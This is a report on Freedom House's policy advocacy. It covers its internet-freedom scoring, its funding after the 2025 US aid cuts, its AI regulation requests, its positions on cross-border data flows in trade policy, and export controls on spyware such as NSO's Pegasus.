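# Freedom House's policy advocacy on AI and digital rights in the United States and abroad

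## How Freedom House turns its research into policy advocacy

Freedom House is a nonprofit organization in Washington, D.C., that publishes research, including ratings of countries' political rights, civil liberties and internet freedom, and lobbies governments to act on it. It also sends money and emergency help to activists abroad. Eleanor Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie, the Republican candidate in the 1940 presidential election, established it in 1941, according to Freedom House's *Financial Statements* (2026). Its original purpose was to promote American involvement in the Second World War and the fight against fascism, according to a press release for its 85th year (Freedom House, 2026). The organization now calls itself nonpartisan.

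Freedom House uses "internet freedom" to mean that the rights people hold offline, such as free expression, access to information and privacy, also apply online. Since 2009 it has measured this in *Freedom on the Net*, a report that scores countries from 0 to 100 and comes with policy recommendations. It has based most of its requests to governments about AI, surveillance technology and the open internet on that report.

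### How a country gets its score

Researchers score each country on 21 questions, guided by nearly 100 subquestions. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* sorts the questions into three categories. Obstacles to access, worth up to 25 points, include high prices and government network shutdowns. Limits on content, worth up to 35, include blocked websites, forced deletions and online propaganda. Violations of user rights, worth up to 40, include surveillance, arrests for online speech and attacks on anonymity. Questions vary in weight, with website blocking counting for six points and the affordability of a connection for three. A country with a total of 70 or more is rated Free, one with 40 to 69 Partly Free, and one with a lower total Not Free.

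Freedom House's scoring has no separate category for AI. AI affects a country's score only through existing questions, such as whether the law forces generative AI systems to restrict lawful material or whether a government buys technology to automate its censorship. A law on the safety testing of AI models would therefore not change a country's score unless it also affected speech, access or privacy.

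Officials can cite the result because it is short, comes out every year and allows comparison between countries. A legislator arguing that a trading partner has become more repressive can point to a number and the published list of questions behind it. In its account of how US aid cuts affected it, Freedom House wrote that technology companies had cited the report when refusing to sell products to authoritarian governments, and that democratic governments had used its analysis when drafting laws. It named no company or law there, so the account alone is not evidence of influence. The number also depends on judgment, since two careful people could disagree about whether self-censorship in a given country deserves one or two points out of four.

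### From a score to a request

Each edition comes with recommendations, usually broad ones, to governments and companies. *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2025), an article on the 2025 edition, highlights a call for democracies to build compatible privacy rules that protect users while letting data cross borders, and another to keep the legal protections that spare platforms from liability for most of what their users post.

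Staff then take this general advice to particular people. They testify when a congressional committee invites them, as Adrian Shahbaz, then vice president for research and analysis, did on digital trade in September 2024. They can also submit written public comments when a government agency asks for views on a rule or policy. In addition, they write policy briefs, which cover one subject at greater length, and shorter policy alerts. Recent examples on Freedom House's *Policy Recommendations* page include a November 2026 brief on using satellite technology to defeat internet shutdowns and an October 2025 alert urging UN member states not to sign the UN Convention against Cybercrime.

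Coalition letters are letters or statements to officials that several organizations sign. A signature shows that Freedom House agreed with the text, but not that it wrote it. Testimony and policy briefs are stronger evidence of Freedom House's own views because it issues them in its own name.

### What the public record contains

No title in Freedom House's online index, *Joint Statements, Testimonies and Advocacy*, mentions artificial intelligence between April 2015 and July 2026. The entries from this period are mostly about political prisoners, such as the Guatemalan journalist Jose Rubén Zamora and the Saudi women's rights activist Salma al-Shehab, and individual countries, on issues such as military aid to Egypt and the crackdown in Hong Kong. The entry closest to AI is a February 2021 coalition letter requesting a federal moratorium on facial recognition. A few others concern broader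 digital policy, including two July 2020 letters against the EARN IT Act, a US bill that opponents regarded as a threat to encryption, and a February 2024 letter urging the Biden administration to protect a free and open internet.

The index is too incomplete to show that Freedom House has had little to say about AI. It omits *Protecting a Free and Open Internet*, the testimony Shahbaz (2024) gave to a House trade subcommittee on September 20, 2024, and *Supporting Activists against CCP Repression*, which a colleague, Wang (2024), gave to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee eight days earlier. Both texts are on the committees' websites. The policy page also has no heading for public comments, so a reader has to look for those in the agencies' files.

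Freedom House develops most of its positions on AI in *Freedom on the Net*. The 2023 edition focused on the repressive uses of AI. In the 2026 edition, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) reviewed how governments had begun to regulate AI-generated content. Vesteinsson mostly approved of narrow laws aimed at a definite harm, such as impersonation or sexual imagery made without consent, though with reservations about some of them. Vesteinsson welcomed the prominent labels that India's rules of February 2026 require on synthetic content, but expected platforms to delete too much because the rules also cut the time they have to remove whatever the authorities flag from 36 hours to three. In the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí, the authorities used a new law against AI impersonation and disinformation to detain two online journalists, even though the law has an exception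 for journalism. These positions, and the recommendations published with them, are the main source for what Freedom House wants on AI. Testimony and public comments are the next most useful source and show what it asked of particular officials. The index of statements is much less useful.

### Money from Washington

The US government has paid for most of Freedom House's work. In the year to June 2024, the last full financial year before the cuts, federal grants supplied $80.0 million of its $90.0 million in revenue, or 89 percent. Freedom House spent most of its program budget on helping activists and civil society groups. Its tax return for the same year reported $79.8 million for this work, out of $86.7 million in program spending, with $4.0 million for research and $2.9 million for policy and advocacy (Freedom House, 2025).

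On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered a freeze on US foreign assistance pending a review. Michigan Public (2025) reported that by mid-February the administration had cut off nearly all federal money for democracy and human rights work abroad. Freedom House lost more than 80 percent of its programs and laid off much of its staff. It stopped producing *Nations in Transit*, a yearly study of democracy in formerly communist countries. Its database of protests in China went offline for several months, until individual donors paid for a relaunch in June 2025. *Freedom in the World*, its flagship report on political rights and civil liberties, receives no government funding, but it also suffered because the organization moved general funds away from it to cover other bills.

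On March 4, 2025, the State Department ended a multiyear grant that had covered half of the annual budget for *Freedom on the Net*. The 2025 edition still covered 72 countries, with support from funders including the Dutch foreign ministry, Google and several foundations. For earlier editions, outside researchers, numbering more than 80 according to *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool of Repression* (Hendrix, 2023), drafted scores and full country reports and then debated the scores at regional meetings. In 2025 Freedom House ended its contracts with those researchers. Its staff did the research and reviewed the scores, consulted independent experts on the scores for a majority of countries, and wrote summaries instead of full reports. Freedom House attributes this reduced process to "budget constraints". Vesteinsson told Iyer and Hendrix that the organization was still working out how to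 deliver the research in future years.

The 2026 edition covers 38 countries, which Freedom House chose to keep a range of regions, types of government and methods of control. In its note to readers, Freedom House describes the other 34 as "paused". The note includes an appeal for donations but no reason for the pause. Lack of money is the obvious explanation after what happened in 2025, but this is an inference.

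The smaller edition is less useful for advocacy because nobody can cite a 2026 score for the 34 missing countries. It also makes global trends harder to compare over time. Vesteinsson reported a sixteenth consecutive year of global decline, with conditions worse in 16 of the 38 countries and better in eight, but the previous year's finding of decline was based on nearly twice as many countries. A change in one country's score from 2025 to 2026 is still meaningful, but a change in its rank is much less so because fewer countries are ranked.

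The accounts do not yet show the full effect of these changes. In the year to June 2025, about half of which came before the freeze, federal grants fell to $64.1 million, but their share of revenue rose to 92.5 percent because other income shrank even faster. Support from companies and foundations dropped from $6.0 million to $2.0 million.

### Can it judge the government that pays it?

Freedom House gets nine in ten of its dollars from the US government, which gives it reasons to go easy on that government. It might score the United States too generously or US rivals too harshly, and it might soften what it asks of the agencies that award its grants. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, notes that critics have called Freedom House biased and "opaque". Freedom House also has a financial interest in some of the policies it advocates. In 2024, Shahbaz's requests to Congress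 included continued funding for work on a free and open internet, and Freedom House was itself receiving a federal grant for such work.

Freedom House says in its *Acknowledgements* (2025) that "Our donors have no influence over the content of our publications." It also uses private donations from within the United States to pay for all research and activities concerning the country, so that no federal money goes into the US score.

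That score fell by three points in the 2025 edition, to 73, according to Freedom House's press release. Iyer and Hendrix's summary of the reasons includes the detention of foreign nationals whose visas the administration had revoked over nonviolent online speech, and "politicized investigations" of media and technology companies by two federal regulators. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) also lists the dismantling of US foreign aid among the new obstacles for people who defend internet freedom. The score stayed at 73 in 2026. Vesteinsson wrote that the pressures behind the earlier drop had persisted, and gave the example of a Tennessee man whom police jailed for 37 days over a Facebook meme about the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The United States remains in the Free category but would drop out of it if it lost four more points.

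The lower US score shows that Freedom House will criticize a sitting administration in print. It shows less about how the organization treats a government that is paying for the report, because the State Department had ended its grant about eight months before the score came out. Keeping federal money out of the US research also does not remove the wider dependence, since the people who set the US score work for an organization that has relied on federal grants. That dependence creates a motive for bias but does not show that the scores are biased. The questions and scores are public, so a critic who thinks a country's score is wrong can identify which question was scored incorrectly.

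The same worry now applies to companies. Freedom House's *FOTN 2018 Acknowledgements* (2018) lists Google as a donor, and its *Acknowledgements* (2026) lists both Google and Meta among the donors to *Freedom in the World*. Freedom House recommends how governments should regulate firms like these, and such donors will matter more if private money replaces federal money.

### Who runs it and who writes on technology

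Jamie Fly became chief executive on February 2, 2026. Board chair Norman Willox, announcing the appointment, spoke of a "pivot" toward a mix of private and public funding. Fly had run Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, a broadcaster that the US government funds, and had advised the Republican senator Marco Rubio from 2013 to 2017. From 2023 to 2025, according to Freedom House's *Jamie Fly* biography, Fly was senior counselor at Palantir Technologies, working on the defense of Ukraine. Palantir sells data-analysis software to governments, including their military and security agencies, which makes Fly's time there relevant to Freedom House's positions on surveillance technology. Nothing in the public record shows that Fly's background has changed those positions. Freedom House's *Board & Leadership* page names Yana Gorokhovskaia as director of research and analysis and Katie LaRoque as director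 of policy and advocacy.

A small group does Freedom House's technology work. Allie Funk and Kian Vesteinsson were main authors of the 2023 edition on AI. Vesteinsson wrote the main essay of the 2025 edition with Grant Baker and wrote the 2026 essay alone. When the 2025 edition came out, Jennifer Brody was a deputy director handling technology policy and advocacy.

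## US rules for AI and for data that crosses borders

In February 2021, more than two years before it made AI the theme of *Freedom on the Net*, Freedom House signed a coalition letter asking President Biden to stop federal agencies from using facial recognition. The letter's contact person worked for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a nonprofit that litigates and lobbies on civil rights. According to the ACLU (2021), more than 40 organizations backed the letter. Nothing in it suggests that Freedom House staff wrote any of the text.

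Freedom House's *Coalition Letter Requests Federal Moratorium on the Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) asked President Biden to order a moratorium on federal use of facial recognition and other biometric technology, to keep state and local governments from buying facial recognition with federal money, and to support a bill by Senator Edward Markey that would write the moratorium into law. At least fifteen cities and towns had already passed their own bans, but these did not apply to federal agencies such as the FBI.

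The signatories objected partly to the systems' errors. The researcher Joy Buolamwini had found that commercial systems failed up to a third of the time on the faces of Black women, and police had wrongly arrested three Black men after false matches. The signatories also argued that a perfectly accurate system would be dangerous, because a government could use it to follow everyone's movements in public. But they asked for a moratorium only "so long as bias pervades these systems" and Congress had not authorized their use. Read literally, those terms would let the moratorium lapse once the software became accurate, and agencies could then do the mass tracking that the signatories feared.

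Biden never ordered the moratorium, and Markey's bill did not pass during his presidency. Freedom House did not push for the moratorium in its own name. In 2023 it asked European negotiators to prohibit facial recognition in the EU's AI Act but made no similar request to the US government. It advised governments in general that biometric surveillance should be legal, necessary and proportionate, a standard that could allow some uses.

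### The AI demands of 2023

Freedom House's 2022 recommendations mentioned AI only briefly, mainly as one of the technologies whose export democracies should limit. The 2023 recommendations had a separate section on AI. By then Freedom House's researchers had found people using generative AI to distort political, social or religious information in 16 countries. In Nigeria, for example, an AI-manipulated audio clip seemed to capture an opposition presidential candidate planning to rig the February 2023 election. Vesteinsson told Hendrix that the count was probably too low, because AI-made material is hard to identify.

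In its 2023 recommendations, Freedom House asked governments to write several protections into AI law. Independent auditors would examine AI products, and companies would have to reveal more about how they design, test and use them. The law would also require human rights impact assessments, which identify, before or during a system's use, whose rights it could harm and how to prevent that. People would receive notice that an automated system was in use, an explanation, and the option of a human reviewer. For instance, if a platform's software deleted a journalist's post, the journalist would learn that software had made the decision and could ask for a person to review it. Anyone who suffered discrimination by an AI system could appeal and seek redress.

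Much of this follows the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a nonbinding set of principles that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022. Freedom House wanted Biden to put the Blueprint's protections into an executive order and Congress to turn such principles into binding law. A law was more valuable because a later president can cancel an executive order. Freedom House also wanted the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, to prohibit parties, committees and candidates from intentionally misrepresenting candidates in advertising with AI-generated or altered imagery.

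Freedom House also made two older demands. The first was a comprehensive federal privacy law that would let companies collect only the data they needed for a specific purpose and bar them from reusing it for another. Freedom House thought this especially relevant to generative AI, which depends on collecting online material without people's consent. The second was to reform or repeal Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. That section lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants, and the agencies pick up Americans' messages in the process.

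| Demand in 2023 | Last confirmed outcome, to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Executive order with the Blueprint's protections | Biden signed an AI order on October 30, 2023. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. |
| Binding, rights-based AI statute | Congress has passed none. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 covers only intimate images that people share without consent. |
| FEC ban on deceptive AI imagery in campaign advertising | The FEC declined to write a new rule in September 2024. It stated that its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation already applies to AI. |
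| Comprehensive federal privacy law | The American Privacy Rights Act, a bipartisan proposal, stalled in the House in 2024. No later law is confirmed. |
| Reform or repeal of Section 702 | Congress renewed it in April 2024 for two years, without requiring a warrant to search for Americans' messages. What followed in 2026 is unconfirmed. |

No available source credits Freedom House with any of these outcomes. Biden's order comes closest to what Freedom House requested, but the administration was already drafting it at the time of the request. In its 2022 recommendations, Freedom House backed the American Data Privacy and Protection Act and wanted it to state clearly that states could pass stronger laws. The bill died at the end of that year, and in later recommendations Freedom House called for a privacy law without naming a bill. Freedom House's index of letters and testimony lists no public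 comment to a US agency on AI and no position on the 2026 bills in Congress to regulate frontier AI (the most capable models).

### Narrower advice after 2023

In 2024, a year with many national elections, Freedom House focused its AI advice on political campaigns. It wanted governments to require labels on campaign advertisements with AI-generated images, audio or video, and to consider how to prohibit deceptive uses such as faking a statement by an opponent. This time it asked Congress to direct the FEC to write a rule. It repeated its requests on privacy and Section 702 but no longer asked for an AI statute or independent audits of AI products.

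The 2025 recommendations name no US law or agency. Their advice on AI centers on systems that governments build or use. Freedom House wanted each government to identify the main risks to rights, let affected communities comment, carry out a plan to reduce the risks, and check whether the plan had worked. It also wanted governments to collect only the data that a service needs. The advice is weaker than the 2023 version in one respect, because Freedom House no longer asked for an outside auditor, and a government assessing its own system may overlook problems it would prefer not to find. The new advice also covers systems that rules for companies might miss, such as a state-backed model adapted to a national language or culture. Freedom House warned that such customization should never take priority over human rights.

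It gave no reason for dropping the US demands. The loss of staff and money could explain the change, as could the administration's recent revocation of the AI order. Fear of offending Washington is a less likely explanation, since the same edition lowered the US score.

By 2026 Freedom House had laws to assess, most of them narrow. In February 2026 Britain extended a law against creating or commissioning sexual imagery without consent to cover AI tools. Vesteinsson endorsed efforts of this kind in the 2026 essay. Australia decided to apply its age checks to some AI companies, especially those that offer "companions" simulating friendship or romance. Vesteinsson thought such products could harm vulnerable users, especially minors, but that age checks also create privacy and security risks. Vesteinsson called the TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal ban an important step against online sexual abuse,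 but cited civil society groups' complaint that the Act's rules for removing content, in force since May 2026, lack safeguards against false reports.

The arrests in the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí show a risk in rules like the election rule that Freedom House sought in 2023. The two journalists had apparently angered the authorities by reporting on a video in which a gang accused the state's governor of corruption. Any ban on deceptive AI content needs someone to decide what is fake, and here the governor, whom the video embarrassed, said that it was AI-generated. The FEC proposal carried less of this risk because it would have bound only parties, committees and candidates, and only when they deliberately misrepresented someone. India's three-hour deadline for removing flagged content carries more of it, because platforms have almost no time to judge whether a complaint is honest.

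### The fight over data flows

Freedom House has a longer record on digital trade than on AI legislation. The dispute began in e-commerce talks among a group of World Trade Organization (WTO) members, where the first Trump administration proposed rules in 2019 to let data cross borders freely and to prohibit data localization, meaning laws that require data about a country's residents to be stored on servers in that country. The proposals would also have kept governments from requiring reviews of source code, the instructions that programmers write. US Trade Representative Katherine Tai withdrew the proposals in October 2023, though the United States stayed in the talks (Reuters, *US drops digital trade demands at WTO*). Her office said that many countries were still reconsidering their approach to data and source code, and that it wanted to leave "enough policy space" for those debates (USTR,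 2023).

The decision split Democrats. Senator Ron Wyden called it a win for China, while Senator Elizabeth Warren praised Tai for resisting technology lobbyists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, sided with Wyden.

Funk and Brody (2023), two Freedom House staff members, argued in *Reversal of US Trade Policy Threatens the Free and Open Internet* that the withdrawal would encourage more governments to demand local data storage. Freedom House had already counted at least 23 countries that proposed or passed such requirements between June 2021 and May 2022. They reasoned that a government that wants a user's data from an American company often has to go through a legal process if the data is stored abroad. If the data is stored locally, the company has much less power to refuse. It has even less if the law also requires it to keep an office in the country, because refusing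 could endanger its employees. Their example was Rwanda, where companies must store data locally unless a regulator that is not independent allows otherwise. The Rwandan authorities have placed agents inside telecommunications companies and used private messages to prosecute dissidents.

Funk and Brody thought the United States could regulate technology companies by other means, including a privacy law, antitrust suits and transparency rules for AI.

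On February 26, 2024, as a WTO ministerial conference opened, Freedom House and six other organizations made the case in a letter to Tai and the secretaries of state and commerce. The others included the ACLU, the Wikimedia Foundation and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. The ACLU's (2024) published copy lists an ACLU address as the contact, but the passages on Rwanda, on Uzbekistan's blocking of social media platforms and on companies' local staff match Funk and Brody's article almost word for word. This is good evidence that some of the text came from Freedom House's staff.

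Other advocacy groups supported Tai's decision. Citizens Trade Campaign and 40 other organizations (2024) argued in a letter to Biden earlier that month, *Thank You for Withdrawing U.S. Support for Extreme “Digital Trade” Proposals*, that the rules would have given technology firms nearly absolute control of personal data. They said a government could not, for example, have stopped companies from sending Americans' data to bad actors overseas. They also objected to a rule against discriminating between domestic and foreign digital products, because a trading partner could use it to attack a law as a trade barrier if the law hit foreign firms harder, even if it treated all large firms alike. Two of these groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Defending Rights & Dissent, had signed the facial recognition letter with Freedom House three years before.

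In response to this kind of criticism, Freedom House and its co-signatories wrote that the EU's data protection regulation and California's privacy law had existed for years without a credible challenge to either under trade law. The European example is weak because the EU is not a party to the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), the best-known treaty with strict rules of this type. California's law is a better example, since Canada or Mexico could have complained about it. The signatories also pointed out that the USMCA lets a government restrict data flows to "achieve a legitimate public policy objective".

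Freedom House's own policy depends on that exception. Each year it recommends letting data flow to jurisdictions "with similar levels of protection". A government that applied this test would sometimes have to block a transfer, and under a free-flow rule it could do so only by relying on an exception. The two camps therefore disagree more about whether a trade panel would read the exceptions broadly than about whether governments may regulate.

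Shahbaz carried the argument to the House trade subcommittee in September 2024, speaking for Freedom House alone. Russia was the starkest example in the testimony. The government there makes companies store users' data locally and hand it to the security services on request, and it has been building a "sovereign internet" that it could cut off from the rest of the world during protests. Shahbaz asked Congress to do five things:

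- press the Biden administration and its successor to commit USTR firmly to the free flow of data;
- ensure strong US participation in multilateral institutions;
- make trade policy take account of a potential partner's human rights record, including on internet freedom;
- keep funding work on a free and open internet, including tools that get around censorship;
- pass a law requiring more transparency from technology companies, with access to platform data for vetted researchers.

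The final request is relevant to the dispute with Tai's supporters because it means Freedom House asked for both open data flows and tighter regulation of technology firms in the same testimony.

After the change of administration, Freedom House tried again with a smaller coalition. On March 31, 2025, it joined the ACLU, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Internet Society and its Washington chapter in writing to the new Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. The Internet Society's *Open Letter to US Trade Representative* (2025) defends the same four positions as the year before, on data flows, localization, source code and discrimination against foreign products. The signatories adapted their case to Greer by praising the trade agreements of the first Trump administration, writing much more about innovation and American leadership, and dropping the 2024 passages on civil rights and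 discriminatory algorithms.

### Source code and AI audits

Both letters oppose forcing companies to disclose source code, on the grounds that competitors could steal it and attackers could search it for weaknesses. In 2023, Freedom House had called for mandatory independent audits of AI, which would conflict with this position if auditors needed the code.

Many audits do not require source code. An auditor can test a hiring system by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race and comparing the results. Reading a modern AI system's code also reveals fairly little, because the model's behavior depends mostly on numbers learned from data. But a regulator who finds that a system treats two groups differently may have to look inside it to learn why, and a flat ban on demanding code would make that harder.

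The 2024 signatories wrote that source-code rules should "still permit sufficient transparency around algorithmic systems" to guard against discrimination, and they quoted senators who wanted governments to keep access to code for investigations, examinations and consumer safety. The USMCA already has an exception for such access. It lets a regulator or court demand code for a specific investigation or examination if it protects the code from leaks. With such an exception, Tai's supporters overstate the rule's effect when they claim it would "forbid meaningful government oversight altogether."

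An exception for regulators still does not clearly cover independent auditors, who are usually outside firms or researchers. Nor does a power to investigate a specific case clearly cover routine checks of every risky system before its release. A treaty could deal with both problems, for instance by letting regulators appoint outside auditors who must keep the code secret, but the signatories proposed no wording. The 2025 letter adds to the problem by accepting disclosure to courts and regulators only if the demand is "narrowly tailored" and comes with privacy and security assurances. Broad, regular audits would have trouble meeting that standard.

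It is less clear how much Freedom House cares about the source-code rule. Its staff members Funk and Brody defended data flows without mentioning source code, as did their colleague Shahbaz. All three also called for more openness about companies' algorithms. The source-code position appears only in the coalition letters, and Freedom House probably accepted it to get a joint text with groups that cared about it more.

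### Trade policy under Greer

Greer has pursued some of what the 2025 letter sought, mostly through deals with individual countries. In October 2025 Malaysia promised to ensure that businesses could transfer data "across trusted borders", according to USTR's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. It also agreed to support a permanent ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions.

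In March 2026, at a WTO ministerial conference in Cameroon, 66 members, including China but not the United States, endorsed an e-commerce agreement. ITIF's *WTO’s MC14 Let the E-Commerce Moratorium Expire* (2026) points out that the agreement neither guarantees free data flows nor bans data localization, and that it leaves source code unprotected. The conference also failed to renew a moratorium on digital tariffs that had been in place since 1998. According to ITIF, the United States wanted to make the moratorium permanent and offered to accept five years, while Brazil and Turkey would accept no more than two. The lapse does not itself impose any tariff, as Malay Mail (2026) noted, but Freedom House and its partners had listed such tariffs among the restrictions they opposed. In USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference*, Greer invited willing countries to sign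 a separate ban outside the WTO.

It would be hard to trace any of this to Freedom House. The first Trump administration had written the 2019 proposals itself, and a business coalition reminded Greer, in a letter on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce site, that he had championed such rules before. Shahbaz's request for strong American participation in multilateral institutions has had a mixed reception. The second Trump administration kept its funding commitments to the WTO and prepared actively for the conference in Cameroon. After the conference failed, Greer said the WTO would play only a limited role in future trade policy.

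## Controls on the sale of surveillance technology and spyware

Freedom House wants governments to restrict the trade in surveillance tools, although it also wants them to let data cross borders. The usual means is an export control, which requires a government license to sell certain goods, software or technology abroad. Some of Freedom House's requests concern commercial spyware, software that private firms sell mostly to governments and that secretly extracts data from a target's device.

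### How a license rule stops a sale

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of civilian products that also have military or police uses. An American company exporting a surveillance product first looks for it on the Commerce Control List, which describes controlled items by their technical features and gives the reasons for controlling each one. The list includes systems for delivering software that breaks into a device and some tools for monitoring traffic across a whole network. For many items, the company then checks a chart to see whether it needs a license to export to the destination country. Devices that secretly intercept communications need a license for every country.

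If the sale needs a license, the company tells BIS who will use the product and for what. BIS consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and can approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse. A company that ships without the license breaks the law.

Until October 2020, U.S. export officials considered human rights mainly when reviewing exports of police equipment. The Commerce Department then extended that review to nearly all controlled items. Freedom House noted in its 2022 recommendations that the policy now restricts exports that buyers might use for human rights abuses. The rule sets no threshold for that risk, so decisions depend heavily on what officials know about the buyer.

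This test does not apply to many surveillance products because they are not on the list. A company can export ordinary security cameras and much facial recognition software to most countries without a license. In July 2024 BIS proposed to control facial recognition systems designed for mass surveillance, and to require licenses for more sales to the security services of certain countries. Freedom House's index lists an October 2024 policy alert, almost certainly about this plan, whose title calls the proposed controls a win for human rights. BIS had not adopted them when President Biden left office in January 2025.

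A longer control list would restrict more legitimate trade. Network operators use traffic-monitoring tools to find faults, and police can search a phone under a warrant. The Commerce Department faced this problem in 2015 when it proposed broad controls on intrusion software. Security researchers objected that they would need licenses to share information about software flaws across borders, and companies rely on that information to learn what to fix. Commerce withdrew the proposal, and in 2021 it issued a narrower rule that exempted most ordinary cybersecurity work. The episode suggests that controls work better when they depend on the buyer and the intended use as well as the technology.

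### NSO Group and the Entity List

American export licensing could not have stopped the best-known spyware sales because the seller, NSO Group, was Israeli. Israel's defense ministry licensed exports of the company's Pegasus spyware, which can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. NSO said it sold only to vetted governments, for fighting crime and terrorism.

In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that text messages sent to the Emirati human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor contained links that would have installed NSO Group's Pegasus spyware. In 2019 WhatsApp sued NSO, alleging that the company had helped attackers target about 1,400 devices through WhatsApp's calling feature. In July 2021 Amnesty International and a group of news organizations published evidence of Pegasus on the phones of journalists and activists in several countries.

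On November 3, 2021, the Commerce Department put NSO on the Entity List, its list of foreign organizations to which exports need a special license. A committee of officials from several departments can add a firm if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe the firm is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. Commerce said NSO had supplied spyware to governments that used it against journalists, activists, academics and embassy workers, among others.

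The listing required any company, American or foreign, to get a license before supplying NSO with items under US export jurisdiction, including ordinary servers and software that most customers can buy freely. Commerce said it would presume against granting these licenses. The listing did not forbid anyone to buy Pegasus, and the Entity List cannot freeze a firm's assets or block most of its dealings with Americans, as Treasury sanctions can.

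Even so, NSO's business suffered. Moody's cut NSO's credit rating later that month, when the company had roughly $500 million of debt. In 2022 the American defense contractor L3Harris explored buying NSO's technology but dropped the idea after the White House objected. NSO then cut about 100 jobs and replaced its chief executive. Lawsuits and bad publicity were also hurting the company, so the listing was not the only cause.

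The listing did not end the abuse either. The phone of Galina Timchenko, publisher of the exiled Russian news site Meduza, was infected with Pegasus in February 2023, fifteen months after the listing. Freedom House cited her case in an undated submission calling for better export controls. It also cited the presence of spyware on the devices of people close to the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi before his murder.

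Governments that cannot buy from one firm can also turn to another, including suppliers in China. The Commerce Department listed the Chinese camera maker Hikvision in 2019 over abuses in Xinjiang, but the company kept selling cameras around the world. It had a large home market and could replace many American parts. NSO was easier to hurt because it was smaller, in debt and dependent on foreign investors. A listing is therefore weakest against large companies that can do without American goods and money.

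### What Freedom House asked for, and when

Freedom House's requests on exports changed from one edition of *Freedom on the Net* to the next.

| Request | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra scrutiny of exports to countries it rates Not Free or Partly Free | Yes | No | No | No |
| More abusive firms on the Entity List | No | Yes | No, but it praised earlier listings | No |
| Annual public reports by exporters | Yes, as a legal duty | Yes, but voluntary | Yes, but voluntary | No |
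| A law making the March 2023 spyware order permanent | No, since the order came later | Yes | Yes | No |

The reporting request also became weaker in substance. In 2022 Freedom House wanted governments to make exporters publish the countries they sold to, the human rights concerns in each, the checks they made before selling, any violations that followed and their efforts to limit the harm. By 2023 it was asking companies to publish their checks, what they required of resellers, how they spotted suspicious requests from customers, and a list of countries. The new version dealt more directly with sales through middlemen, but it no longer asked companies to disclose violations.

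In the 2023 edition, Freedom House asked Commerce to apply the same restrictions to other firms whose government clients had used their products against journalists and activists, but it named no companies. Commerce had already listed four companies in the Intellexa and Cytrox group, makers of the Predator spyware, in July 2023, about three months before that edition came out.

Executive Order 14093, issued in March 2023, restricts buyers rather than sellers by barring federal agencies from operational use of commercial spyware that threatens US security or carries a significant risk of misuse by foreign governments. Because the US government is a large potential customer, a vendor that hopes to sell to it has a reason to refuse abusive clients. Freedom House wanted Congress to make the prohibition permanent law.

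### Should a rating decide who gets more scrutiny?

The 2022 request for closer review of exports to countries with poor ratings would have given Freedom House unusual weight in a government decision. There is a precedent in the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency that uses Freedom House's scores on political rights and civil liberties to help decide which countries may receive its grants. The request was also milder than a ban, because officials could still approve a sale to a low-rated country after reviewing it.

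The policy still has practical problems. It is unclear from the 2022 text whether the policy refers to the ratings in *Freedom on the Net* or those in *Freedom in the World*, which covers nearly every country. If it refers to *Freedom on the Net*, the 34 countries missing from the 2026 edition have no current rating. Small changes in score could also matter. Vesteinsson reported that Georgia fell from Free to Partly Free in the 2026 edition, and under this policy that change alone would have brought closer review of exports there.

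A more serious difficulty is that governments in free countries misuse spyware too. In its spring 2025 newsletter, Freedom House (2025) reported that members of an Italian migrants' rights group and a local journalist had learned that someone had targeted their phones. An Italian official reportedly admitted that the intelligence services had authorized using spyware against some of them. Freedom House rates Italy Free, so a sale to its intelligence services would not have triggered the extra review. Ratings could help officials decide where to look first, but they are a poor substitute for evidence about the particular agency buying the spyware.

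### Agreements with other governments

If the United States alone refuses a sale, a supplier in another country can make it. The United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway announced the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative in December 2021 to reduce this problem, with support from Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. In March 2023, more than 20 governments endorsed its code of conduct, under which they would consider human rights when licensing exports and share information about risks. The code is voluntary, and each government still makes its own licensing decisions.

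The same month, 11 governments issued the Joint Statement on Efforts to Counter the Proliferation and Misuse of Commercial Spyware. They promised to limit their own use of spyware, prevent exports to users likely to abuse it, and share information. More governments joined later. Freedom House did not create either agreement. In 2023 it asked the governments involved to keep their commitments and recruit others, and it criticized the European Commission for taking no formal action on spyware after the European Parliament's inquiry.

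EU rules require licenses for listed surveillance products. A "catch-all" clause can also cover an unlisted product if the exporter knows that the buyer may use it for repression. According to TechRadar's *2025 Digital rights review*, the digital rights group Access Now thinks weak clauses of this kind and "uneven national practices" still leave room for evasion. A company refused a license in one member state may find a more lenient authority in another.

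Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to bring governments, companies and civil society together on commercial hacking tools. Its Code of Practice for States followed in April 2025. The code is broader than an export agreement because it covers how governments buy and use such tools as well as how they regulate sellers. In its newsletter, Freedom House called the code "a step in the right direction" but said it "falls short in some key areas," without naming them.

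The code is not binding, so a government can endorse it and then ignore it without penalty. In *Tackling Spyware Abuse*, Amirfar (2026) argued that states should work toward a binding, enforceable framework. That would address this weakness, but governments that buy spyware for their own intelligence services have little reason to accept strict limits, and a treaty would leave much of the market unregulated if the main buyers and sellers refused to join.

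### A form for reporting abuse

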